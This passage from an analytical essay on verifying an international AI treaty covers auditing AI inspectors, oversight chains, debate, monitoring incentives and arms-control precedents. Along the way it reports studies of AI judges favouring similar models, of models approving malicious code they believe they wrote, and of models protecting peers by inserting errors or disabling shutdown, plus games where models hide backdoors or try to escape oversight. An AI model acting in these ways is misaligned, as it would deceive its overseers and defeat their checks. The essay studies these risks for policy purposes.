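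A government's own model may also overrate an inspector that resembles it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models grade the answers of 39 others without an answer key. One of the nine, a large version of Alibaba's Qwen, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen's answers as correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, which the researchers could score exactly, Llama got 51% right and the smaller Qwen got 41%. All nine graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy.

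Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes. They measured similarity on multiple-choice questions and did not establish what caused the correlation. But if the trend continues, two inspectors will become worse at catching each other's errors as both become more capable.

Letting the inspector check its own work is cheaper, but whether it works depends partly on how the auditors present the material. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the safety or correctness of actions. The models often rated an action as safer when it appeared earlier in the conversation as their own than when a user presented it in a new conversation. In one experiment, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions hidden in a file. Simply telling the model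 that it had written the code had little effect. An inspector should therefore review its old verdicts in a new session, as if they had come from somebody else.

The evidence that models favour their own answers is weaker than it once seemed. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) repeated four earlier studies with an extra control, replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Judges often preferred that answer too, apparently because they found the question hard. About half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant.

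One model may also deliberately protect another. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight models tested sometimes did so, for example by inserting errors into their answers or disabling a shutdown process. Nobody had told them to, and they knew only about past interactions with the other model. If an auditing model knows that an unfavorable report will get the inspector shut down, it may have a similar reason to write a favorable one. The auditors should therefore ask it to grade individual cases without telling it what depends on the result.

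Human experts are the obvious alternative. They are slow and may learn a rival's secrets, but neither drawback matters much for planted cases, which can be free of state secrets. At two hours per case, four people could check 300 in about a month. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that AI judges on a panel share. Experts from both countries could build such a set. Checking 3,000 cases would take about three person-years, which is still cheap for a treaty. It would be much harder to find people who could recognise a forbidden discovery better than the inspector can.

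### Who audits frontier models today

Independent institutes could bring such people together, and a few already examine frontier models. AISI, for instance, was able to test GPT-6 Astra before its release and without some of its safeguards. In August 2026, METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation of how the agents behind the Hugging Face breach had behaved, reasoned and worked together. Outsiders need access to the developer's records to study an agent's reasoning in such detail.

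American companies have since promised to use outside auditors more regularly. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on frontier AI. According to National Law Review, each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and bring in an independent external auditor to assess both. An independent board committee is to receive the auditors' reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

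The accord is voluntary and leaves out most of what would make an audit credible to a rival government. It doesn't define independence, set qualifications for auditors or prescribe tests. The companies can choose and pay their own auditors, and don't have to publish the results. It also doesn't specify what an auditor may see, so a company could show the auditor the finished model but withhold its training data and internal logs. National Law Review notes that a company-selected auditor can still do a meaningful review, depending on the scope of the audit and the safeguards for the auditor's independence.

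California's 2025 frontier AI law, as passed, requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks, but it does not require developers to use any.

An independent auditor must also be free to say that a test was inconclusive. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results weren't reliable. A treaty should let auditors do the same and specify whether the inspector keeps working in the meantime. Otherwise the governments would have a strong incentive to treat an inconclusive audit as a pass.

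Auditors of a treaty inspector would need far more access than the accord guarantees, including the model's parameters, its training data and code, and a record of its past verdicts. One government would have to give all this to people its rival had helped choose. The auditors would also probably need AI models to review the material, and both governments would want to know who had checked those models.

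## Does the chain of auditors come to an end?

The auditor regress is the problem that every auditor seems to need another auditor, which would rule out trusting any AI inspector. The argument has three premises:

1. The parties can trust an inspector only after somebody has audited it.
2. Only a system about as capable as the inspector can audit it properly.
3. A system that capable falls under the agreement's own limits, and the parties have no more reason to trust it than the inspector, so it needs an audit too.

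If all three are true, the chain of auditors either never ends or returns to a model that is already under suspicion.

The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards that a husband sets over his wife, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) applies his question to AI systems that oversee other AI systems. The economist Leonid Hurwicz took up the same question in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). He observed that societies enforce many of their rules fairly well, even though "an infinity of guardians is not usually available" and enforcement would seem to require one. The chain must therefore often stop somewhere.

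### When checking is easier than doing

Most people would have to try one divisor after another to find the two prime numbers whose product is 8,051. Confirming that they are 83 and 97 takes a single multiplication, and it doesn't matter who supplied the answer or why. For questions like this, an auditor can be much less capable than the system it audits.

Proof checkers use the same idea. They take a proof with every step written in a formal language and check that each step follows from a short list of logical rules. A checker needs no mathematical insight, and its core can be short enough for one person to read. Even if a powerful and dishonest AI system wrote the proof, a sound checker would reject any false step. People would still have to trust the checker, the computer it runs on, and their own wording of the statement, since a correct proof of the wrong statement would not help them.

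The parties could ask for proofs of narrow claims about software, such as that the program controlling the sealed room's output can release only "compliant" or "not compliant". But nobody knows how to write "this code contains no forbidden research" in a formal language. For most inspection questions, the best evidence is something another person can repeat or look at.

Accusations are usually easier to check than findings that nothing is wrong. If an inspector claims that a change makes training more efficient, engineers can train two small models, one with the change and one without, and compare them. If it reports that a million files contain nothing forbidden, it can't offer comparable evidence, and anyone who doubts the report has to search the files again. A weak auditor can therefore protect the inspected government from false accusations much better than it can protect that government's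 rival from missed violations.

| Inspection question | What a weaker auditor can check | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Did the declared training produce this model? | Repeated segments of the training | Cheating in segments nobody repeated |
| Does this change make training more efficient? | Small models trained with and without it | Gains that appear only at large scale |
| Can the model carry out a given cyberattack? | A successful attack on a practice system | Whether a failure was deliberate |
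| Do these files hide forbidden research? | Any example the inspector finds | That there are no others |
| What was the research for? | Documents and interviews | Whether the authors were honest |

The parties can make some hard questions easier by putting the burden of proof on the developer, as the list of approved methods in Scher and colleagues' draft does for training code. This works less well for hidden skills, because developers can't easily prove that a model lacks an ability.

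Debate tries to extend the advantage of checking to questions that have no formal proof. Two AI models argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge, who may be a person. The hope is that a model can point out its opponent's false step even when the judge would never have found it alone. In an inspection, one model might argue that a program hides an advance and the other that it is routine maintenance. Each reply would narrow the dispute until the judge had to decide only what one line of code does.

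The evidence for debate is encouraging but limited. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments in which judges heard either a debate or a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were less accurate with the single adviser, and human judges often went wrong because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that under idealised assumptions, debate can favour the truth even against a much stronger opponent. But according to *The Oversight Game* (2025), research on weak models judging strong ones found that oversight breaks down when the gap in ability is too large.

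Debate also fails if the two debaters cooperate to deceive the judge. Rival governments may be able to reduce this risk, since each could supply its own debater and would have an interest in exposing the other's errors. But both debaters would need to see the disputed code, so the debate would have to take place inside the sealed room, and the judge might still learn secrets from it.

### A chain of small steps

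An auditor might be only somewhat weaker than the inspector. People could audit a small model, which could help them audit a somewhat stronger one, and so on until the chain reached the inspector. Under an agreement this chain would be finite, because it would not have to go beyond the most capable inspector the parties allow.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how reliable such a chain would be. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from deceiving it or escaping its control. They related each model's skill in each game to its general ability, using Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. A player 400 points ahead of its opponent should win ten games out of eleven. The table shows the estimated chance of successful oversight when the opponent is 400 points ahead of the overseer in general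 ability and the chain between them has the best number of steps.

| Game | What happens | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Two models argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge | 51.7% |
| Mafia | One player hides among five others, who try to vote it out | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | A model hides a fault in a working program, and the overseer looks for it | 10.0% |
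| Wargames | A model tries to escape from a fictional AI company | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is barely above the 50% a judge would get by choosing at random, even though it looks by far the best result.

Backdoor Code is the closest to inspecting training code. The opponent adds a fault to a short program without making it fail its ordinary tests, and the overseer has to flag the program as suspicious. More capable opponents won more often, mostly because more of their backdoors worked; their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the overseer. Even the strongest opponents did not significantly exceed a 50% success rate against the weakest overseers, so the 10.0% figure evidently comes from extending the fitted trend beyond the contests played. However, the backdoors were simpler than real ones and often obvious to people, whereas a government could spread a forbidden change across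 many files.

Adding steps to the chain makes each gap smaller, but every step has to succeed. The next table applies Engels and colleagues' formula to a 400-point gap in two invented games. An overseer facing an equally capable opponent wins 99% of the time in the first game and half the time in the second. In both games, each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game.

| Number of steps | Overseer has a large advantage | Evenly matched |
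|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 94.0% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 93.8% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 93.2% | 1.7% |

A second step helps only when the task favours the overseer, and a third does slight harm. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is best in the evenly matched game. When the task strongly favours the overseer, the best number of steps approaches one for every 174 points or so. In practice, the parties should make violations easier to find, for instance by requiring developers to submit small, documented changes, before they add auditors.

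Long chains of audits need very reliable steps. If five independent audits each succeed 90% of the time, all five succeed only 59% of the time. That figure could be as high as 90% if the audits tended to fail together, and it would be 50% if their failures never coincided. For five independent audits to all succeed 90% of the time, each would have to succeed about 98% of the time.

If the parties replace the inspector every year for 20 years and each audit has a 99% chance of success, the chance that all 20 succeed is 82%. At 90% per audit, it falls to 12%. Engels and colleagues make a similar calculation for failures that cause a permanent loss of control. Failing to catch a bad treaty inspector might not be permanent, because later auditors could discover it with better methods. But they would be less likely to do so if the bad inspector had helped build or approve its replacement.

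Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and calculated the results for longer chains. They also told the models to deceive the overseer, and such models may not be a good substitute for ones trained to deceive. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier AI company using this kind of oversight protocol in production.

### Guards in a circle

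A finite number of auditors can also watch one another. Hurwicz imagines three guards, the first watching a treasure, the second watching the first, and the third watching the second. The first guard also watches the third, so every guard is watched. Under a treaty, American experts might audit the inspector, Chinese experts might audit the Americans' work, and the technical body might audit the Chinese experts. The Americans would also audit the technical body.

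Hurwicz states that this works only if watching someone makes them honest. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, doubts that it would, because each guard has some indirect control over his own guard, and all three guards could agree to share the treasure.

Strulovici also proves that a chain of purely self-interested monitors fails under ordinary conditions. If a monitor catches his neighbour cheating, the neighbour will offer a bribe to avoid punishment, so the monitor reports the cheating only if his reward is at least as large as the neighbour's punishment. But a large reward also gives him a reason to make accusations without investigating. To deter that, the next monitor must be able to catch and punish him, and needs an even larger reward to refuse his bribe.

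Because investigations sometimes miss wrongdoing, the rewards have to keep growing. If an investigation costs a tenth of the largest reward available and catches 80% of wrongdoing, Strulovici's formula requires rewards to rise by at least 2% with each monitor, so they eventually exceed any budget. Ending the chain early doesn't help, because the last monitor has nobody checking him and no reason to investigate. The monitor before him can then safely invent accusations, and the problem spreads to each earlier monitor, back to the first.

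Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, found a way to motivate a monitor without having a second monitor check on him. In his example, Ann owns a restaurant and pays Bob to count the till each night and report any mismatch with the bills. If she pays him extra for reporting a mismatch, he will report one without counting, and if she pays him the same whatever he reports, he still has no reason to count. So on some nights Ann secretly takes money from the till, and pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch. On other nights she pays him only if he doesn't report one. Bob has to count the money to know which report will get him paid.

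A 2010 draft by Rahman gives the formal version, in which an employer secretly tells a worker to idle on some occasions and pays the monitor for reporting correctly whether the worker worked. The reward for reporting idleness has to be larger when idleness is rarer. If the worker idles 1% of the time, under Rahman's formula, the monitor receives 100 times the cost of monitoring for a correct report of idleness and about 1.01 times that cost for a correct report of work. A monitor who always reported "working" without looking would then do no better than one who checked. The employer could reduce the reward for reporting idleness by arranging more of it, but would lose more work.

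The planted violations in an inspector's audit could serve the same purpose as the money missing from Ann's till. An AI inspector isn't paid, so the payments would apply to the people and agencies that operate it. Developers could also reward a model in training for correct reports, but this would work only if the model couldn't distinguish planted cases from real ones.

In a 2009 draft, Rahman concludes that "nobody needs to monitor the monitor". If a monitor's misconduct changes the pattern of his reports, the employer can discourage it with payments. If it leaves the pattern unchanged whatever the worker does, the monitor is still detecting the worker's misconduct, which is his job. This argument is good for a monitor whose only product is his report, but an AI inspector that reported every violation correctly could still leak the code it read, which would make it unacceptable to the state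 it inspected.

Rahman's scheme fails if the worker tells the monitor about the secret instructions, because then neither has to make an effort. This is less likely between rival governments, since a Chinese laboratory that had agreed to plant a violation would have little reason to warn American inspectors about it. Rivalry also reduces the need for payments to motivate inspectors, because a government that fears its rival's violations already wants its inspectors to find them. It may also want them to report violations that don't exist, but Rahman's rule would penalise those reports wherever the technical body knew the right answer.

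Rahman's scheme also fails if the worker is the employer, so an inspected state must not control the tests. Yet under Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States and China could use their vetoes and their hold on the technical body's budget to influence tests on their own territory. Strulovici points out that corruption between the employer and the worker defeats the scheme too. In a treaty, an inspected state could bribe the technical body's staff to reveal which violations were planted.

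Collusion is most likely where the two governments want the same thing. For example, both might prefer to keep an inspector that had crossed a limit, or to overlook similar violations by each other's companies. Their rivalry would then not protect the agreement, and other countries would bear much of the risk. Hurwicz thinks voters can be the final guardians in a democracy, because they have both a reason to remove corrupt officials and the power to do it. Other member states have a similar reason to object to collusion, but they would need access to the audits and some power to act on them.

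Hurwicz also mentions devices that need no guard, such as spikes that slash the tyres of cars using the wrong exit from a car park. A sealed room with no network connection restrains an AI inspector in the same way, whatever the inspector's intentions. People still have to check the room, but doing so doesn't require any of the restricted AI capabilities.

### How much doubt will governments accept?

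Governments can also end the chain by deciding that they have checked enough. The test-ban dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year was partly about where to stop. Daley claims in War on the Rocks that neither number came from a technical expert, but the diplomatic record suggests he is only partly right.

Arthur Dean, who had led the American delegation, explained the earlier US figures in a letter of February 1963 (Dean 1963, *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*). He recalled that the US position was one inspection for every five seismic events that instruments could not identify. Soviet scientists had claimed there were no more than 60 such events a year in the Soviet Union, which would mean 12 inspections. American scientists thought there were many more, so the United States would have asked for up to 20. Partly because of American research on detection,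 Dean then lowered the figure to between eight and ten. Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five (Burr and Montford 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*).

Seismologists could estimate how many events would remain unidentified, but they could not decide whether inspecting one in five was enough. The next table shows the effect of that choice, assuming 60 unidentified events a year, some of them secret tests, and inspectors who chose at random which ones to visit.

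| Inspections a year | Chance of visiting the site of a single secret test | Chance of visiting at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 23% |
| 7 | 12% | 47% |
| 12 | 20% | 69% |

Real inspectors would have done better than this by choosing the most suspicious events. But they might also have used fewer inspections than the treaty allowed. Dean told the Soviet negotiator that with only two or three inspections a year, the United States could really use only one, because it would always have to keep one in reserve.

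The two governments also had different worries. In his January 1963 reply to Kennedy, Khrushchev wrote that inspection was generally unnecessary and that he had accepted two or three only to reach an agreement. *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (Kennedy, 1963) had offered safeguards against spying on the way to a site. But Khrushchev later wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. Each added inspection that reduced America's doubt also risked exposing that weakness, so better seismology could narrow the dispute but not settle it.

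Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, saw some risk in the American position on inspections but thought the country would be in greater danger without a treaty. Christian Herter, secretary of state under Eisenhower, had been willing to accept an imperfect system because it would still discourage cheating. Conservative Republican senators had insisted on an ironclad one, and any treaty needed the Senate's approval.

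Burr and Montford point out that underground tests became routine after the 1963 treaty left them out. An AI agreement could fail similarly if the parties accepted a compute cap, which they can check fairly well, but gave up on restricting the research that makes models under the cap more capable.

Governments may also tolerate less doubt about AI than they did about nuclear tests. The two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, so one more secret test would have added little to what either side knew. A single hidden advance in AI could matter much more if it led to a breakout that the other side could not answer. A government that feared such a breakout might find a miss rate of even a few per cent too high. One that expected its rival to gain only a small, temporary lead could accept a much higher rate.

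### What the parties would still have to trust

The need for further auditors is weakest where the inspector produces evidence that others can test. If a model points to a forbidden change, engineers can run the experiment themselves, so the parties do not need to trust the model. Human experts can also serve as auditors, because an agreement would limit only AI systems. For repeated training, known attacks and specific accusations, the chain can therefore end with people and physical tests.

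The argument is much harder to answer for clearances. An auditor looking for a new method hidden in a large body of code, or for a skill that a model conceals, may need to be nearly as capable as whoever hid it. A second model helps if it makes different mistakes, and auditors can plant violations to measure how often the inspector misses the kinds of cheating they can imagine. Neither check can rule out a method that nobody has thought of.

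Even with good evidence, each government would have to trust its own experts, the people who checked the hardware, and whoever chose the test cases. It would also have to believe that its rival still wanted the agreement enough not to block unwelcome results. Each government can only estimate how much harm a violation that no auditor can find would do, and compare that with the danger of having no agreement.

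## How have earlier treaties exempted research and inspection from their own bans?

Governments that ban a weapon usually allow some people to keep working with it, because doctors need antidotes, soldiers need protective masks, and inspectors need to know what a violation looks like. Five such exemptions, written between 1946 and 1993, differ in who may use them, how much they allow, and who checks compliance.

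### An authority that would study the bomb

The closest precedent for an AI inspector is the Atomic Development Authority, a proposed United Nations body that was never created. The US State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), often called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, proposed that the Authority own the world's uranium and thorium mines, run every plant that could make bomb material, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries would be allowed to do safer work themselves under licence, such as running small research reactors.

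The report's reason for letting the Authority study explosives is much the same as the case for a capable AI inspector. It argued that a body that only policed others would soon "not know enough to be able to recognize new elements of danger". New discoveries would also move the line between safe and dangerous work, and only a well-informed body could redraw it. The report also doubted that good scientists would take a job that was only policing, and expected it to attract the kind of man who had joined the Prohibition squads.

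The Authority's monopoly would also have made cheating easier to spot. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other mine would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to judge what its owner planned to do with the ore.

The Authority could not have defended its plants against the countries they stood in. The Acheson–Lilienthal report therefore proposed spreading them around the world, so that if one government seized the plants on its soil, its rivals would have similar plants on theirs. The report's plan for overseeing the Authority itself was less developed. It suggested that a UN organ, perhaps the Security Council, supervise the Authority roughly as congressional committees supervise American agencies.

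Bernard Baruch presented the American version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission that June. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) gave the Authority the "sole and exclusive right" to research atomic explosives and added punishments that no great power could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, instead proposed starting with an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, as the American ambassador reported by telegram (Smith, 1946). At the end of the year, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The lack of Soviet support was enough to stop the plan, because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council.

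The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, suggests that the plan would have failed however it was drafted. Soviet foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov called it a way to preserve the American nuclear monopoly. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build his own bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

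So nobody found out whether an international body could safely research the weapon it was guarding against. The research monopoly probably made the plan harder for Moscow to accept, because Soviet scientists would have had to stop work on explosives while the United States still had people who knew how to build a bomb. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) mentions a similar monopoly for AI, in which a joint international project would have the sole right to carry out certain advanced development. Whichever country was ahead when such a project began would have the same advantage.

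### Exemptions with a number

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has the most detailed exemption. It bans chemical weapons but lets states use toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes and for "protective purposes", meaning work directly related to protection against such chemicals. Its strictest rules apply to Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin and mustard gas.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a state may hold at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total and acquire at most one tonne a year. It must make most of them at a single small plant, with no reaction vessel larger than 100 litres. One other site may make up to 10 kg a year for protective work. Further sites may each make up to 10 kg a year for research or medicine, and laboratories may each make less than 100 g a year for those purposes without declaring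 it.

Each state approves its own sites, but it must describe a new site to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) at least 180 days before it opens. The state also reports what each declared site made in the previous year and forecasts what the site will make in the next. OPCW inspectors visit the sites and can monitor them with instruments. At the 10 kg sites, they check that the amounts match the declared figures and fit the declared purpose.

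A state could easily evade the annual limits if they applied only to each site, but the one-tonne limit applies to the whole state. A government making a tonne in undeclared laboratories would need more than 10,000 of them, and the chemicals would still count toward its total. The draft AI treaty does not limit a state's total across training runs.

The exemption carries risk, because a tonne of nerve agent could kill a great many people. But one tonne is far too little to fight a war with. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents when it joined.

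The list of chemicals has gone out of date more than the limits have. OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) records that the parties changed Schedule 1 for the first time in 2019, when they added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical. This followed the 2018 poisoning in England of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet chemists had developed decades earlier. Using an unlisted chemical as a weapon was already illegal, but the rules on Schedule 1 production did not cover unlisted chemicals. OPCW (2020) then told members that the declaration rules for Schedule 1 plants applied to the new entries. A list of approved AI training methods could go out of date in the same way, and much faster.

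Nuclear inspections have a comparable exemption. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are not diverting nuclear material to bombs. The IAEA's model for these inspection agreements, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972, INFCIRC/153), requires it to exempt up to 1 kg in total of plutonium and enriched uranium from inspection if a state asks, as well as some tonnes of less dangerous material. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium, eight times the exempt amount, as roughly enough for a bomb.

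The one-kilogram allowance is weighted by enrichment. Uranium enriched to 20% or more counts at its weight multiplied by its enrichment, and uranium below 20% counts at its weight multiplied by five times the square of its enrichment. The allowance covers 5 kg of uranium at 20% or 80 kg at 5%. Parties to an AI agreement could similarly weight training compute by the efficiency of the training method. However, instruments can measure enrichment, while experts would have to estimate a method's efficiency.

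INFCIRC/153 also exempts plutonium and enriched uranium used "in gram quantities or less as a sensing component in instruments". This exemption for detectors offers little help with AI, because the few grams in a detector are no use to a bomb-maker, while an AI inspector may rely on the restricted ability itself to detect violations.

These nuclear exemptions release material from inspection, but the state still may not use it in a weapon. The chemical exemption instead permits production that would otherwise be illegal and keeps most of it under inspection.

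Neither exemption was the main weakness in its system. Iraq built a secret nuclear weapons programme while it had a full inspection agreement. The problem was hidden sites, and a smaller allowance at declared sites would not have exposed them. The IAEA later acknowledged that its system had concentrated on what states declared, and in 1997 its board approved a model protocol that gave inspectors more legal authority to look for undeclared work.

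### Exemptions without a number

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. It doesn't define what quantity is justified, so each government decides what its own defence programme needs. The convention has no inspectorate. A state that suspects another of a breach can complain to the Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto. Since the late 1980s the parties have exchanged unverified declarations about their laboratories and defence programmes.

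The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and then broke it on a huge scale, partly through an organisation called Biopreparat that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed tainted meat. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the weapons programme only in 1992.

American work caused a different kind of dispute. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that the CIA had built a model of a Soviet germ bomblet to study how it worked, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial equipment, where it made only harmless bacteria. The Pentagon also planned to reproduce a modified anthrax strain to find out whether the American vaccine worked against it. Officials said all of this was defensive, because nobody can protect people from a weapon they don't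 understand. This was the Acheson–Lilienthal argument, but made by a single government about its own secret projects.

Critics replied that the United States would have been alarmed to discover the same projects in another country. The bomblet was the hardest to defend, because the convention's separate ban on delivery devices doesn't mention protective purposes. Two months earlier, the United States had rejected a draft protocol that would have added mandatory declarations and visits, partly to protect the secrets of its defence programme and its companies.

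A limit in grams would probably not have settled either case, because germs multiply, and a laboratory with a legal vial and large enough fermenters can grow far more than the limit. An inspectorate would have helped more, since it might have found the Soviet factories and could have given other governments some evidence about what the Americans were doing.

INFCIRC/153 has another open-ended exemption, for nuclear material used for military purposes other than weapons. The text names no examples, but the usual one is fuel for submarine reactors, some of which run on uranium that could also be used in a bomb. The state promises not to make weapons with the material, and inspections of it stop while it is in military use. The IAEA has to agree to the arrangements, but it has no say over the military activity and receives no secret information about it. It is told the total quantity and composition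 of the uninspected material in the country, but there is no upper limit on that quantity.

For about fifty years no state used this clause. Australia and Brazil, which both want nuclear-powered submarines, have since begun discussing arrangements with the IAEA. The exemption therefore has no record of success or failure. In principle, the IAEA can compare the fuel that went into military use with the fuel that comes out, after allowing for what the reactor has consumed. If a government borrowed an AI inspector for secret military work and returned the file unchanged, the same comparison would not reveal whether the military had kept a copy.

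### Whales and a test of purpose

The 1946 whaling convention lets each member government decide the size of its own research exemption. Under Article VIII, a government can give its nationals permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", in whatever numbers it thinks fit, and whaling under these permits is exempt from the convention's other rules. The International Whaling Commission's Scientific Committee can comment on proposed permits but cannot block them.

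The commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982. Japan objected but withdrew its objection in 1986. The following season it began a research programme that killed more than 6,700 Antarctic minke whales over 18 years. A second programme, JARPA II, started in 2005, with yearly targets of about 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales. The whalers sold the meat, which the convention allows. Australia took Japan to court in 2010.

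In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice asked whether Japan's programme involved scientific research and, if so, whether its design and conduct, in the use of lethal methods, were reasonable in relation to its stated aims. The judges declined to define science, judge the merit of the research or decide the case on officials' private motives. A government could have other reasons for a programme, but the research aims alone had to justify the number of whales killed.

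The court accepted that JARPA II was broadly scientific, but did not accept that it needed to kill so many whales. Japan had doubled the minke target although the new programme's aims largely overlapped with the old one's. Japan had also not studied whether non-lethal methods could replace some of the killing.

Japan also caught far fewer whales than it claimed to need. In the 2012–13 season it took 103 minke, about 12% of the target. Over seven seasons it killed 18 fin whales and no humpbacks. Yet it never revised its aims or targets, and it said that smaller catches could still give useful results. After killing about 3,600 minke, it could cite two peer-reviewed papers, neither of which addressed the programme's aims. The court ruled by twelve votes to four that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research and ordered Japan to revoke them.

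*Dissenting opinion of Judge Yusuf* argues that evaluating a research plan was the Scientific Committee's job, not the court's. Yusuf also found it inconsistent to call the activities scientific research and then deny that the permits were for that purpose. His first objection would be stronger if the committee had been able to refuse a permit. The second seems weaker, since a programme can do some real science and still kill more whales than the science requires.

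A court could apply this test to an AI inspector without knowing its developers' real aims. Suppose a model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP catches as many planted violations as one trained with 3 × 10^24. A government that insisted on the second would have to explain why inspection needed six times the compute, much as Japan had to explain why it needed 850 whales.

But the judgment came more than eight years after JARPA II began, and the court could hear the case only because both countries had accepted its jurisdiction. In 2015 Japan started a smaller research programme, with a target of 333 minke whales a year, and stopped accepting the court's jurisdiction over disputes about marine life. In 2019 it left the convention and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

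### What made the exemptions hold

The table treats the two kinds of nuclear exemption separately because they work so differently.

| Case | Exempt activity | Who grants it | Quantity limit | Who inspects | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Research on atomic explosives by the Authority | The Authority's charter | None stated | A UN organ would oversee the Authority | Never adopted |
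| Chemical weapons | Research, medical and protective use of Schedule 1 chemicals | Each state, within treaty rules | 1 tonne per state | OPCW, except at the smallest laboratories | Known major violations happened elsewhere |
| Biological weapons | Protective and other peaceful work | Each state | None | Nobody | Soviet violations and disputes over American projects |
| Small nuclear quantities | Keeping material outside inspection | IAEA, on request | 1 kg, weighted, plus some less dangerous material; grams in each instrument | Nobody while exempt | Iraq's main effort was at undeclared sites |
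| Military nuclear uses | Uses such as submarine fuel | The state, after arrangements with the IAEA | None | Nobody while in use | Unused for about fifty years |
| Scientific whaling | Killing whales for research | Each state | Whatever the state chooses | Scientific Committee comments only | Court ruled against Japan in 2014 |

Quantity limits worked best when the treaty set them and they were low compared with what a violator would need. Japan's whaling permits also had limits, but Japan chose them itself. A state that wants a chemical arsenal gains little from diverting the tonne it may legally hold, so it has to build something bigger in secret, which verifiers can look for by other means.

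Outside inspection probably matters more than the exact limit. The chemical and biological conventions both allow protective work, and the clearest difference between them is that the chemical convention lets foreign inspectors visit facilities. But six exemptions are too few to prove this. Another possible explanation is that governments had little reason to abuse the chemical exemption, since many armies had lost interest in chemical weapons by 1997.

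The whaling test is most useful where no sensible numerical limit exists, as with biological defence or the size of an AI inspector. It works better if someone applies it before the exempt activity starts. The exemption clause in Scher and colleagues' draft at least gives the decision on an exemption to the technical body instead of the party that wants it.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

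If a thief takes 1 kg of nerve agent from a 10 kg stock, an inspector can detect the loss by weighing what remains. The IAEA's methods depend on the same kind of accounting, and its inspectors report any "material unaccounted for". A thief who copies an AI model leaves the original unchanged, so checking its hash would not reveal the theft. A model with 700 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 700 gigabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can copy in under ten minutes.

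The thief still needs chips to run the copy, which somewhat limits the harm it can do. But Scher and colleagues' draft lets anyone keep 16 H100s unmonitored, and that allowance is safer for training a model than for running one. At 4 × 10^14 operations per chip per second, training a model with 10^24 FLOP would take those chips about five years. They also have about 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to run the stolen 700-gigabyte inspector immediately. Because a model can be copied, a single stolen copy can be the start of an arsenal in a way that a gram of nerve agent can't. In this respect AI is closest to biology, where the exemption has the worst record.

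A government that seized an AI inspector could put it to work the same day, so other countries would also have much less warning than if it had seized a nuclear plant. Baruch estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might need 12 months to produce a bomb, or less if it had prepared in secret. The Acheson–Lilienthal report estimated that diverting specially treated fuel from a power reactor would take two or three years to yield a few weapons. The 1946 remedy of giving every side similar facilities would be easy to apply to AI, since each government could have a copy of the inspector, but each would then have the ability they had agreed to restrict.

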